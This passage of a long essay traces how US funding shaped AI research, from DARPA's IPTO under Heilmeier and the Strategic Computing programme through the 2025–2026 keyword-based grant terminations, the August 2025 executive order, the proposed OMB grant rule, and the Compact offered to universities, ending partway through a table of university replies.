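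Heilmeier required every proposal to answer a set of questions he called a catechism, about what current practice could not do, what was new about the idea, how to measure success, and what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be. As he remembered it, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to "get the money to the good people and don't ask any questions". He called this irresponsible, with an expletive, and said that they wanted a cashier's booth in the Pentagon. When researchers told him that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he read the material himself and often concluded that the work was too unfocused to deserve funding.

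Earlier IPTO directors had looked for research that would benefit the country, including its military, but Heilmeier read military usefulness more narrowly, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. He backed a simulated Navy command centre and computers designed for LISP, McCarthy's programming language. Robert Kahn's research on computer networks also did well because the military could already use it. Kahn and Heilmeier had been graduate students together, which may also have helped. Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974, but Heilmeier drove him out.

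DARPA's funding fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976 and had not recovered by 1979, as its director Robert Fossum told Congress in 1981. IPTO's budget was flat under Heilmeier, so any increase for applications had to come from other work.

AI researchers had meanwhile given sceptics much to criticise. In 1960 Herbert Simon, Newell's collaborator, had predicted that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. The first large loss of funding came well before the amendment, after a panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the NSF and the CIA published a damning report on machine translation in 1966 and American funding for the subject dried up.

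Britain offers a comparison without a military relevance test. In 1973 the Science Research Council, a civilian funder, published a survey of AI by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in the field. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped explain the brain. He opposed research meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and was especially critical of robotics. Accounts of the period usually blame his report for a collapse in British support for AI.

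The report may have justified the funding cuts more than it caused them. Haigh, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, writes that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Even so, the British case shows that a civilian council could stop supporting AI research without any rule about military functions.

Lighthill's influence in the United States is uncertain. His report led the Defense Department to set up its own panel, which included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. The panel's work informed Heilmeier, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran IPTO, said of the Lighthill report that "it didn't affect this country".

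On this evidence, the amendment was probably a minor cause of the cuts and a larger cause of the change in how IPTO and its researchers described their work. Falling budgets meant that DARPA could not fund everything, and Heilmeier's demand for applications, strengthened by disappointment with the results, largely determined what it refused. The amendment may still have contributed to the cuts by influencing Heilmeier. He had been at the Pentagon since the early 1970s, when Congress was making clear that it wanted military benefits from research, and Roland and Shiman think he brought this attitude to DARPA. There is no way to know how he would have acted if the amendment had failed.

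The episode also shows how fragile the earlier freedom was. Researchers at MIT and Stanford could follow their own ideas because a few officials trusted them. No rule guaranteed this freedom, so a new director could end it without any change in the law.

### Strategic Computing

Kahn became IPTO's director in 1979 and set out to restore basic research. He made a larger budget a condition of taking the job, and by 1982 IPTO had $82 million. He wanted much more, partly because in October 1981 Japan had announced a ten-year programme to build computers with human intelligence. Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, knew how to win support in Washington for more spending. He linked it to President Reagan's military build-up and to fears in Congress about Japanese competition.

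The result was DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for new computing technology and its "application to critical problems in defense". The programme was to last ten years and cost $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing computer research. Kahn pictured it as a pyramid, with chip-making and other infrastructure at the bottom, microelectronics, computer designs and AI software in the middle, and machine intelligence at the top. One former programme manager described a growing "competition between the two Bobs" over whose programme it was.

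DARPA chose three applications for Strategic Computing, one for each service, hoping to interest the armed forces in AI. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help fliers, and the Navy a system for managing battles. All three needed fundamental advances, whereas the Apollo programme was mostly engineering on an established scientific base.

The National Research Council gives figures for its first years, which separate the programme from other federal spending on AI research:

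| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86 |
| Defense Department's part of basic research | 32.1 | 58 | 51 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing (all counted as applied) | 49 | 116 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 252 | 274 |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled under Strategic Computing, but funding for applied research grew faster, rising from 58 to 69 per cent of the total. These labels are not entirely reliable, because politics influenced whether agencies classified their programmes as basic or applied.

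The terms of university funding changed as much as the amounts. About 60 per cent of the programme's money went to industry, and DARPA expected universities to work with companies through competitive contracts, so that ideas would reach defence manufacturers. It also paid for more graduate students. According to another Good Science Project essay, new contracting laws in the 1980s required agencies to advertise purchases above $10,000 and wait for bids. Programme managers could no longer arrange funding just by telephoning a researcher they trusted. This was fairer to researchers IPTO had never contacted, but it removed much of the speed and informality that older researchers remembered fondly.

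The balance of funding also shifted from civilian to military agencies. In *Military direction of academic CS research* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Clark Thompson calculated that the NSF had funded most basic academic research in computer science in 1976, but that by 1985 the Defense Department's share was much larger. He concluded that military agencies had come to direct most academic computer science. In Computers and People (1986), he added that a single year's planned $8 billion rise in military research and development was more than five times the NSF's entire budget. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, however, welcomed the steep growth in federal support, according to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*.

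Thompson's figures show who paid for the research, but not necessarily who directed it. Philip Agre, who earned his doctorate at MIT's AI Laboratory in 1988, left a more revealing account. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, had built a program that played a video game by improvising instead of planning its moves ahead. They considered the work lonely and rather rebellious. Their 1987 paper became widely cited, which Agre attributed partly to luck, because Strategic Computing had turned military attention to robots that could act autonomously on a battlefield. Research papers on planning soon began to discuss unpredictable environments at length. Agre wondered whether the change in military thinking had influenced his choice of subject or made his laboratory more patient with it, and decided that he could not know.

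Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence. Contractors struggled to meet the highly visible milestones of the three applications, and the market for LISP computers, which depended heavily on the programme, collapsed when cheaper workstations appeared. DARPA's managers kept the parts that were working and renamed the effort high-performance computing. Its goal changed from building intelligent machines to solving "grand challenges" such as modelling the weather. Defenders of military funding can point to DART, an AI system that helped plan troop and supply movements in the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART had justified everything the agency ever spent on AI.

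Funding conditions also affected the history of the programme, which DARPA had commissioned from Roland and Shiman. Duke University, where they worked, spent months negotiating over who would control the findings. Their second contract, in 1995, required the buyer's approval before publication. Soon afterwards a new office director decided to cancel it. He thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help DARPA's enemies. He relented, then changed his mind again. Roland ended the project early when he could not get a written promise of further money, and Duke helped to cover the shortfall. The book came out in 2002 with its criticisms of DARPA in place. The two historians wrote that they came to feel "a painful empathy" for the computer researchers they were studying.

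### Taking the money or refusing it

Several of the best-known AI researchers found military money freer than the alternatives. Haigh reports that Minsky thought it was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education Departments would have been. McCarthy, who was raised by communist parents, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s while ARPA was funding his laboratory. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War budget to their own obsessions. This is good evidence of how IPTO treated its favourites, but people at the universities it passed over might have described the system differently.

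Agre judged that if AI had been a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate school, and its officers knowingly gave fellowships to students who opposed militarism. ARPA supported him later, during many months in which he was also reading a great deal of philosophy and literary theory. But he did not conclude that the field had been independent. Researchers could pursue broad topics such as planning, vision and learning as they liked, and officials could easily explain those topics in military terms, so the funder did not need to give orders when both sides already agreed about what was interesting.

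Boston Review (2024) quotes Agre's remark and asks why, if researchers were so free, so few radical or subversive innovations emerged. Military money is one possible reason, but Agre himself put much of the blame on the field's own habits. He found that his colleagues could hardly imagine an alternative to their methods and tended to dismiss any he offered as nothing new. A civilian funder that relied on the same people to review proposals might well have funded the same research.

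At MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and rearrange a set of toy blocks. It became one of the laboratory's showpieces for ARPA. He was also involved in obtaining money from IPTO, according to the summary of *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991). In the late 1980s he was president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of concern about computers in nuclear war. In a 1987 paper on Strategic Computing and the universities, he warned that the conditions attached to military money could be subtle.

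Benjamin Kuipers, another AI researcher, refuses all military funding and has turned down some tempting offers. He told Trinity News that some military-funded research is certainly virtuous, but that his refusal is a testimony, and "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". His argument is about what a scientist should be seen to support, so it would apply equally to a grant that left the researcher completely free.

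Joanna Bryson made the opposite decision despite her pacifist leanings, as she describes in *Why I took military funding* (2016). When the offer came in 2008, a friend asked how she could consider work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson replied that she worked in AI and put all her code online for anyone to use. Since an army could download the code without funding her, refusing the money would not have kept her work out of military hands. Refusing might have changed what she worked on next, but neither her argument nor Kuipers's addresses that possibility.

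## Screening and ending grants: US rules since 2025

In 2025 several US agencies searched the text of their grants for listed words and used the matches to decide which ones to end, often in the middle of the work. This method, called keyword screening, was quicker than the Pentagon's review of its research under the Mansfield Amendment, when staff had to write down a military purpose for each of about 6,600 projects.

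The fullest account of how agencies chose which grants to end comes from a lawsuit that University of California (UC) researchers filed in June 2025 after losing their grants. In July 2026 the agencies signed agreed statements of fact instead of going through discovery, in which each side hands over evidence. According to the researchers' lawyers, in an account published by Chambers, the NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Defense and Transportation Departments, and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) admitted choosing grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration".

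### Lists of words

The NSF used the longest list, with hundreds of terms. It told the court that it took them from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, Higher Ed Dive reported. Cruz had used keyword searches to conclude that more than a quarter of new NSF grants went to projects that "pushed far-left perspectives" (Zhang and Daniel, 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). Democratic staff on the House science committee published a rebuttal of his method in April 2025, the month the NSF began its mass terminations.

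The agencies' lists included these terms:

| Agency | Examples |
|---|---|
| NSF | advocates, biases, discrimination, equitable, hate speech, historically, institutional, minority |
| NIH | health equity, workforce diversity, structural racism, sexual orientation |
| Defense Department | pay equity, neurodiversity, climate change, decarbonization, solar, wind |
| Transportation Department | transportation equity, disadvantaged communities |
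| NEH | environmental justice, transgenderism, diversity |

Some of these phrases identify a subject fairly reliably, but others, such as "historically" and "institutional", could appear in a proposal about almost anything. Even a good match shows only a project's subject, not what it will conclude. A study showing that hate speech filters do not work would match "hate speech" just as well as a proposal to build one, which is presumably why the agencies' statement includes the words "presumed to express".

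The NSF ran its list through an internal search tool and chose which grants to end "using general criteria", without assessing each one. It then sent form letters. It told the court that it had not considered what each researcher would lose, and that it had not moved the money to other projects.

The NIH gave the court more detail and in some cases named the phrase that had caused a termination. It cancelled an $800,000 grant to UC San Francisco for a study of discrimination and health among older gay men because the title contained "structural racism". UC Irvine lost about $256,000 for a project on recruiting minority students into science because of the phrase "workforce diversity". Both grants have since been reinstated under court orders. Higher Ed Dive found that dozens of other projects lost their NIH grants, regardless of their subject, because they had diversity supplements, which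 are extra sums for supporting researchers from underrepresented groups.

The NIH also said that DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in 2025, may have used AI to pick out grants, according to CalMatters (2026). The Transportation Department ended six grants worth about $42 million. The same person at UC Davis led three of them, and losing those three caused 77 researchers to abandon 79 projects.

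In one round of cuts in October 2025, the Energy Department ended 283 grants in states that Kamala Harris had won and spared 340 in states that Donald Trump had won. According to Chambers, the department admitted that it chose which grants to end based only on how the state had voted.

In all, UC researchers lost more than a thousand grants worth nearly $2 billion. Keyword screening caused only part of this loss. The total also seems to include the Energy Department's cuts and more than $500 million that the government suspended at UCLA during a dispute over the campus. The NSF alone had ended more than $1 billion in awards nationwide by June 2025, according to a complaint filed against it by the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward (2025).

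### Which AI projects lost money

The NSF announced its new priorities in April 2025. Democracy Forward's complaint quotes a statement by the agency's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that projects whose impact was limited to groups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, did not serve NSF priorities. The NSF said on its website that it had terminated awards that did not fit its goals, "including but not limited to" those on diversity, environmental justice and "misinformation/disinformation". The terminations began on 18 April, and Panchanathan resigned six days later.

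Research on misinformation was therefore an announced target. Much of this work uses AI, for instance to detect false claims or fabricated images online. The NSF told the court that it had searched for terms related to misinformation but did not list them. The August 2025 grantmaking order includes a complaint about NSF-funded "censorship tools", so researchers who build such detectors also have good reason to expect trouble with new proposals.

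Research on the fairness of AI systems was at high risk under the new rules, although no announcement singled it out. A typical project tests whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, which would be hard to describe without words like "biases", "discrimination" or "minority". The director's statement about narrow impact could also cover this research.

Robustness and alignment research was in less danger. Neither subject is among the disclosed terms or the NSF's announced targets. Such a project could still match a term by accident. "Biases" is also the technical name for some of the numbers a neural network learns in training. In addition, the NSF has long asked applicants to describe the broader benefits of their research to society, and many have responded by promising to recruit students from underrepresented groups. An abstract about stopping attacks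 on image classifiers could end with such a promise, which a search tool would find.

The court papers do not show how many AI projects lost money or how the losses were divided among these subjects. The NSF gave the court a list of the UC grants it had ended, but the list covers only one university system and does not match search terms to grants. Sorting the country's terminated awards by subject would show which AI projects ended, but the reasons would still be guesses unless the NSF disclosed which terms had matched. A count would also miss researchers who dropped a subject before applying. It is reasonable to infer that misinformation and fairness research was harmed more than robustness and alignment research, but this evidence is not enough to estimate the difference.

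### Which court can restore the money

The UC researchers argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from cancelling a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint expressed. The government answered that the amendment does not require it to fund particular projects or ignore their content, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Thakur v. Trump*. In August 2026 the Justice Department told the court that the First Amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*.

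The government has a point, since nobody can choose among research proposals without judging their content. But five agencies have admitted to selecting by viewpoint, which is harder to defend than selecting by subject or quality.

So far the researchers have mostly won. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ordered agencies to restore grants while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit appeals court affirmed part of one of her orders and reversed part of it on 26 May 2026 (*Thakur v. Trump*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined on 16 November to hear the government's appeal, which left in place the finding that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026). Roughly $1 billion in grants was at stake (Zinshteyn, *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026). But the Supreme Court's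 refusal does not mean the Court agrees with the ruling, and Lin's orders are preliminary. The researchers have asked her for a final judgment, which the agencies could appeal.

The Tucker Act, which sends many claims for money from the federal government to a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims, has been an obstacle for researchers elsewhere. In June 2025 a federal judge found the NIH's directives against diversity research illegal and ordered the agency to restore the grants. The Supreme Court later ruled that the judge had no authority to restore the money and that grant recipients had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. A researcher can therefore win a ruling that a directive is illegal and still have to go to another court for the money. The university usually holds the grant, so the researcher may also have to persuade it to sue.

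The NSF has benefited from the same rule. Several educational and labour organisations sued it in June 2025 over its mass grant terminations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. A judge declined to halt more than $1 billion of cuts while the case went on. The Guardian (2025) reported that the court thought it probably lacked jurisdiction over the claim that the past terminations had broken the law on agency procedure, and that the constitutional claims were also unlikely to succeed. The outcome is hard to reconcile with the UC rulings. One difference is that the NSF had not yet made its admissions about viewpoint, but Lin also issued her first orders without them.

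A ruling in Massachusetts on 17 July 2026 addressed whether a grant's "agency priorities" are those the agency had when it made the award or those it has now. Most termination letters relied on an existing clause about awards that no longer serve these priorities. California and 22 other states argued that no law lets the government cancel a grant because of goals it adopted afterwards, and the judge agreed, CalMatters reported. The administration cannot use a policy change to alter the terms of an existing grant, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*.

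This ruling may be more useful to AI safety researchers than the First Amendment rulings. If an agency ended an alignment project because it now preferred to fund faster chips, researchers would struggle to show that it objected to anyone's viewpoint, but the change in priorities would be plain. However, the ruling is from a trial court and depends on the wording of existing grants.

On 16 September 2026, seventeen researchers filed a class action against the NIH on behalf of others who had lost grants (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency has agreed in principle to settle with the UC researchers, and the NIH has settled with 16 state attorneys general by agreeing to review applications without applying its guidance against diversity research. Harvard also won a First Amendment ruling in 2025, over cuts aimed at the whole university.

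### The August 2025 order

The administration is meanwhile changing the grant terms on which these disputes depend. The White House's *Executive Order 14332* (2025) told agencies to put a termination-for-convenience clause in all future discretionary grants, which they award by choice rather than by formula. It also told them to add the clause to existing grants as far as the law allows, but the Massachusetts ruling appears to leave little room for this unless the recipient agrees.

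The order exempts some awards, including Commerce Department money under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Presumably a company would hesitate to build a factory if the government could withdraw the funding when an official's priorities changed. A professor who has to promise a doctoral student several years of work faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

Under the order, political appointees are involved at three stages of grantmaking. They approve the announcements that invite proposals, so a subject they dislike may never be opened to applicants. They discuss applications with the review panel or agency staff, then review each award before the agency issues it. Once a year, they check whether active awards still fit agency priorities and are making progress.

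Peer review continues under the order, but only as advice. A scientific grant must be reviewed by at least one expert in the field, who may be the agency's own programme officer, so an agency could comply without convening a panel. That would bring civilian science funding closer to how ARPA's computing office worked in the 1960s, when a few officials chose the projects. However, ARPA's officials were usually computer researchers, while an appointee need not have any scientific training.

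Several provisions have little to do with politics. Announcements must be in plain language, so that applicants need less help from lawyers and consultants. Agencies must check whether another agency is already funding the same subject. They should spread awards among many recipients instead of "a select group of repeat players", and value rigorous work above an institution's prestige. Such a rule might have helped the universities of Maryland and Texas in 1965, when they got far less from ARPA than MIT and Stanford did.

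Other provisions favour applicants with lower indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. Under the order, agencies must also, where practicable, require grantees to explain in writing each withdrawal of grant money.

### The rule proposed in May 2026

An executive order directs agencies, and the next president can revoke it. On 29 May 2026, OMB, the White House budget office, and 41 other agencies and departments proposed putting much of the order into binding regulation. The proposal contains more than 320 changes to the government-wide grant rules, according to Agarwal's article for the Association of American Universities (AAU), *Five Ways OMB’s Proposal Could Upend U.S. Science*. Under the proposal, later OMB changes would take effect across the government without each agency having to adopt them.

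The new termination clause would settle the Massachusetts question in the government's favour for grants that contain it. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advises universities, the clause would let an agency end an award that does not serve the agency's priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". The firm thinks this wording is a response to the lawsuits over the 2025 terminations.

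The procedure would also suit mass terminations. The agency would have to give only a brief summary of its reasons, and one set of reasons could cover a whole class of awards. It would not have to offer an appeal unless it was accusing the recipient of breaking the terms. A recipient who thought the termination unlawful could still go to the Court of Federal Claims. Agencies could also suspend an award for up to 90 days while deciding what to do, and the university would have to keep its costs down during that time. A university could lose a postdoctoral researcher to a company after three months without pay, even if the agency then resumed the grant.

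The proposed rule's provision on disparate impact may be the most awkward one for fairness research. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral-looking policy can count as discrimination if it has unequal effects, and researchers often use the idea to test algorithms. The rule would bar the use of grant money to promote or support liability on that basis. Research that measures a hiring algorithm's error rates for men and women might still be allowed, because it does not argue that the algorithm's owner should be liable. But a university lawyer could reasonably tell the researcher to leave out the paragraph on what the law should do about the results.

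The rule would also stop grants from paying most publication costs and all journal subscriptions. Grants could pay for conference travel only if the agency expressly approved it. The travel limit may matter more to AI researchers than the limit on publication fees, because the field's main venues are conferences and researchers can post papers online for free. By refusing to fund travel, officials could make it harder for an author to present an unwelcome result, though the rule would not let them forbid the paper.

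Under the proposal, research awards would normally go only to American organisations. The Wolf Amendment already stops NASA from using government money to work with Chinese entities, and Agarwal writes that the proposal would extend this ban to university researchers funded by any agency. Ropes & Gray also lists Russia and Iran among the countries of concern, and advises universities to check collaborations that receive no direct federal money. Partners in other countries could still receive part of a grant, with more paperwork.

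Supporters can fairly say that the government should not pay for work that helps a rival build better weapons or more capable AI. In AI safety, though, a method for keeping a system under control may be worth sharing with a rival, since an accident with a Chinese system could hurt Americans. Case-by-case review could allow for such sharing better than a general ban. The limits also seem to conflict with Directive 189, which allows only statutes to restrict the conduct of unclassified fundamental research. OMB could reply that it is restricting what its grants pay for and that researchers may collaborate with other funding.

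### Still a proposal

The rule was still a proposal on 7 December 2026, when McLean (2026) described the objections to it in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*. OMB had meant it to take effect on 1 October, but Congress blocked it with a clause in a temporary spending law, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). President Trump signed the law on 2 September. The clause also blocks any substantially similar rule, but it does not restrict OMB after 11 December (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

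In early December no pending spending bill contained an extension of the block, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to voters. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and some House Democrats support an extension. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it has reviewed the comments, and the rule generally could not take effect for another 30 days, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. Even a rule published on 12 December would not normally apply before about 11 January 2027.

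OMB has 496,769 comments to review, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication, used AI to sort about 51,000 of them and classed 94 per cent as opposed. Campaign groups had urged people to write in, so that share is a better measure of how well opponents organised than of public opinion.

A final rule would probably face an immediate court challenge. The law firm Arnold & Porter, quoted in Roll Call, doubts that OMB has the legal authority to issue binding grantmaking regulations rather than guidance, at least for all the changes it wants.

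The block does not suspend the August 2025 order, so appointees continue to review grants. It also doesn't stop an agency from writing similar rules for itself. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, pointed this out when the NSF was proposing such rules. The NSF dropped that plan in November but could revive it.

### Accountability, duplication and waste

The government argues first that grant decisions should be accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not a review panel. The White House also complains of poor coordination between agencies, applicants who win because they can afford expert help, and "too much unfocused research of marginal social utility". Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Roll Call that peer review is "deeply in need of reform" and that making it consistent with the administration's priorities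 is valid.

Some of this is hard to dispute. For decades, academics have complained about the time they spend on grant applications, and a panel drawn from one field is unlikely to conclude that the field deserves less money. The Air Force probably did not need to study whistling swans, and an outsider with the power to ask what a project is for could do some good.

Duplication is a weaker objection to safety research. If two teams test the same model separately and get the same answer, the second team has not wasted its money. The order itself cites irreproducible results as a problem, and finding out which results hold up requires paying someone to repeat the work. Agencies would need to distinguish deliberate replication from accidental duplication.

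The terminations also undermine the argument about waste. Ending a poor project to fund a better one serves taxpayers. Congress had provided the cancelled money for grantmaking, but the five agencies admitted that they had not redirected it to other grants. The researchers' lawyers argue that this violated Congress's power over spending. Whether or not the courts agree, the failure to redirect the money suggests that the purpose of these cuts was not to find better research.

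Universities object most to the appointees and to the loss of appeals. The leaders of Johns Hopkins wrote that the proposed changes would weaken "the merit-based, expert-driven system" behind American research (Singh, 2026, *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*). Agarwal adds that researchers could lose awards even when the science was on track, and that favouring universities with low indirect costs would fund the cheapest science instead of the best. Russ Paulsen, head of the advocacy group Research!America, told Roll Call that stopping a clinical trial because a new official reads the priorities differently would be unjust to the patients who have taken risks for the research.

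The AAU's members have their own interests here, since they receive a lot of federal research money and would lose from the preference for low overheads whether or not it helped science. Their objection to midway termination is stronger because it does not depend on who deserves the money. Stopping a sound project late wastes most of what the government has already spent on it.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different powers. A government can set priorities for new grants openly, and voters can judge the result. Ending an existing grant because it does not match priorities set after the agency approved it adds little to democratic control. The new administration could wait for the grant to run out, which would seldom take more than a few years, and then fund different work. The government should not have to wait if a project is dangerous or fraudulent, but it can already act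 against recipients who break their terms.

### How termination risk favours short projects

The order's annual review gives officials repeated opportunities to end a grant, so longer projects are more likely to be cut short. Suppose, for illustration, that a grant has a 10 per cent chance of being ended each year, independent of other years. A one-year project would then have a 90 per cent chance of finishing, a two-year project 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and a four-year project about 66 per cent (0.9⁴).

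The risk of termination favours shorter projects. A grant could fund one four-year project, which yields its result only at the end, or four one-year projects in a row. If each short project is worth one unit when it finishes and there is no risk of termination, the long project is the better choice when its result is worth more than four units. With the 10 per cent annual risk, the short projects are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 on average, or about 3.1 units. The long project has only a 66 per cent chance of finishing, so its result must be worth about 4.7 units to match that, about 18 per cent more than without the risk.

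The gap is wider if a researcher who loses a one-year grant can get another the next year. The four short projects are then worth 3.6 units on average, and the long one must be worth about 5.5 units, if completed, to match them. In AI safety, this difference would favour testing the latest model for a known fault over spending four years on a theory of why such faults arise.

The risk that a grant will be ended for political reasons matters as much as the grant's length. If a fairness project has a 20 per cent chance of being ended each year and a robustness project has a 5 per cent chance, their chances of lasting four years are 41 and 81 per cent. A researcher who could do either has a reason to propose the robustness project, even if they disagree with the administration.

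Real projects are less fragile than this, since most produce papers along the way and a university may find money to finish the work. But terminations come in waves when an administration changes its mind, so a laboratory with several grants on one subject could lose them all in the same month and have no other grants to cover the loss. The danger is therefore worse than a steady 10 per cent suggests.

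The right to terminate grants could encourage risky research, but only if officials stop projects because the research is going badly. A funder that can stop failing projects can start more projects that might fail, much as an investor backs companies in stages and drops the ones that disappoint. DARPA has long worked in roughly this way. In the UC case, however, the agencies agreed that they had used general criteria and had not assessed how each grant was performing.

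## Conditions on whole universities: the Compact and the settlements

In May 2025 the US Energy Department cancelled about $7 million of Harvard's funding. According to its press notice *ICYMI*, the department wrote to Harvard's president alleging race discrimination in admissions, unequal access to the Harvard Law Review, and antisemitism on campus. A physicist with no part in any of this could lose a grant over these complaints, however good the research was.

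A researcher can respond to a condition on a project by changing the subject, rewording the abstract or applying elsewhere. Only a university's leaders can satisfy a condition on the whole university, and the government uses the researcher's grant to put pressure on them. The pressure is greatest where federal money pays for the most research. These conditions apply regardless of what a laboratory studies, so they give researchers little reason to drop one question for another, and in that respect they distort research less than keyword screening does.

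Some university-wide conditions are decades old. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. An agency can cut off funds for a violation, but only after offering a hearing, making a formal finding and reporting to Congress. It may then cut funds only to the programme, or part of a programme, where it found the discrimination. That limit protects people elsewhere in the university who were not involved.

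### The settlements

In 2025 the administration usually froze universities' funding before negotiating with them. In April, NIH officials received instructions to hold back new awards to Columbia, Brown, Northwestern, Harvard, Cornell and Cornell's medical school, and not to tell the universities whether or why their funds were frozen. *Memorandum and Order* (Burroughs, 2025), the ruling in Harvard's lawsuit, quotes these instructions. Columbia, Brown, Northwestern and Cornell all settled later that year.

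By the end of November 2025, at least six universities had reached agreements with the administration, including Columbia, Pennsylvania and Virginia. More may well have done so since. Columbia agreed to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, while Pennsylvania and Virginia paid nothing. Pennsylvania's agreement was about transgender athletes in women's sport, and its engineers presumably had little influence over the university's policy on that.

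Most of these universities wanted their researchers' funding restored. The Columbia and Brown agreements also affirmed academic freedom (Binkley and Mattise, 2025, *The White House has faced a flurry of rejections*, Associated Press). Columbia's agreement gives the government no authority over faculty hiring, admissions decisions or the content of academic speech. This is useful protection against an official who wants to dictate a syllabus, but it would probably not help a researcher whose grant was ended because an agency's priorities had changed.

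Cornell's agreement seems to come closest to specifying a research topic. The university promised to spend $30 million on research to help American farmers, including work that uses AI and robotics. Cornell has a large agriculture college and may have wanted to do much of this anyway, but the agreement shows that a dispute about campus conduct can lead a university to redirect its own research money.

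The government made further demands of some universities that had already settled. Brown and Pennsylvania had settled by the end of July, and both received the Compact two months later.

### What the Compact required and offered

On 1 October 2025 the White House sent nine universities the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education, with a letter from Education Secretary Linda McMahon and two White House officials. According to the law firm Steptoe, the White House chose these universities because it considered them "good actors". The universities had until 20 October to comment and until 21 November to decide. On 12 October President Trump extended the offer to every college in the country.

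Signatories would have to ignore race and sex in admissions and hiring, require applicants to take a standardised test, freeze tuition for five years and stop inflating grades. International students could make up no more than 15 per cent of their undergraduates. Signatories would also have to define "man" and "woman" by reproductive function. Eos reported that those with endowments above $2 million per undergraduate would have to stop charging tuition to students of the "hard sciences".

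Other terms concerned opinion. Signatories would abolish departments or other units that "purposefully punish, belittle, and even spark violence against conservative ideas". Employees speaking for the university would avoid comment on political events that did not directly affect it, a policy known as institutional neutrality. Signatories would also screen out foreign students who showed hostility to the United States, its allies or its values. Very few of the terms concerned research, and none of the main ones specified what scientists should study.

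In return, the letter offered "substantial and meaningful federal grants" and, where feasible, higher payments for overheads. A White House adviser, May Mailman, said the government would not limit funding to signatories but would give them priority for grants when possible and invite them to White House events. The Compact's introduction, however, left universities free to follow other values "if the institution elects to forego federal benefits".

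Even on Mailman's account, giving some applicants priority penalises the others when the budget is fixed. Suppose an agency has 100 equally good proposals, half of them from signatories, and can pay for 20. Without the Compact, each proposal has a 20 per cent chance of funding. If the agency funds signatories first, their chance rises to 40 per cent and everyone else's falls to zero. The effect would be smaller if officials used the preference only to break ties, but the Compact did not commit them to that.

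The Compact would have required each university to certify its compliance every year and poll its staff and students about it, and the Justice Department would review the results. A university that broke the terms "willfully or negligently" could lose the Compact's benefits for a year, or two years for a repeat violation, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). It would also have to return the federal money it had received in any year of violation, much of which its laboratories would already have spent on salaries, and private gifts from that year if the donors asked.

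False certification is also risky under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A recipient that knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's loss. Steptoe pointed out that many of the Compact's terms were so vague that whether a university had complied could depend on who was enforcing them. For example, proving that a campus was "intellectually open" would be much harder than checking whether tuition had been frozen.

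### Who refused and who accepted

None of the nine signed. Their replies, as Steptoe and Eos recorded them, were these:

| University | Reply, October 2025 | Reason or position |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Declined on the 10th | Funding for science should depend on scientific merit alone |
| Brown | Declined on the 15th | The terms would restrict academic freedom and self-government |
| Pennsylvania | Declined on the 16th | It was already committed to merit and accountability |
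| Southern California | Declined on the 16th | Tying research benefits to the Compact would in time undermine free inquiry |
| Virginia | Declined on the 17th | It wanted no special treatment, and research needs judging on merit |
| Dartmouth | Declined on the 18th | A government compact is the wrong tool, whichever party is in power |
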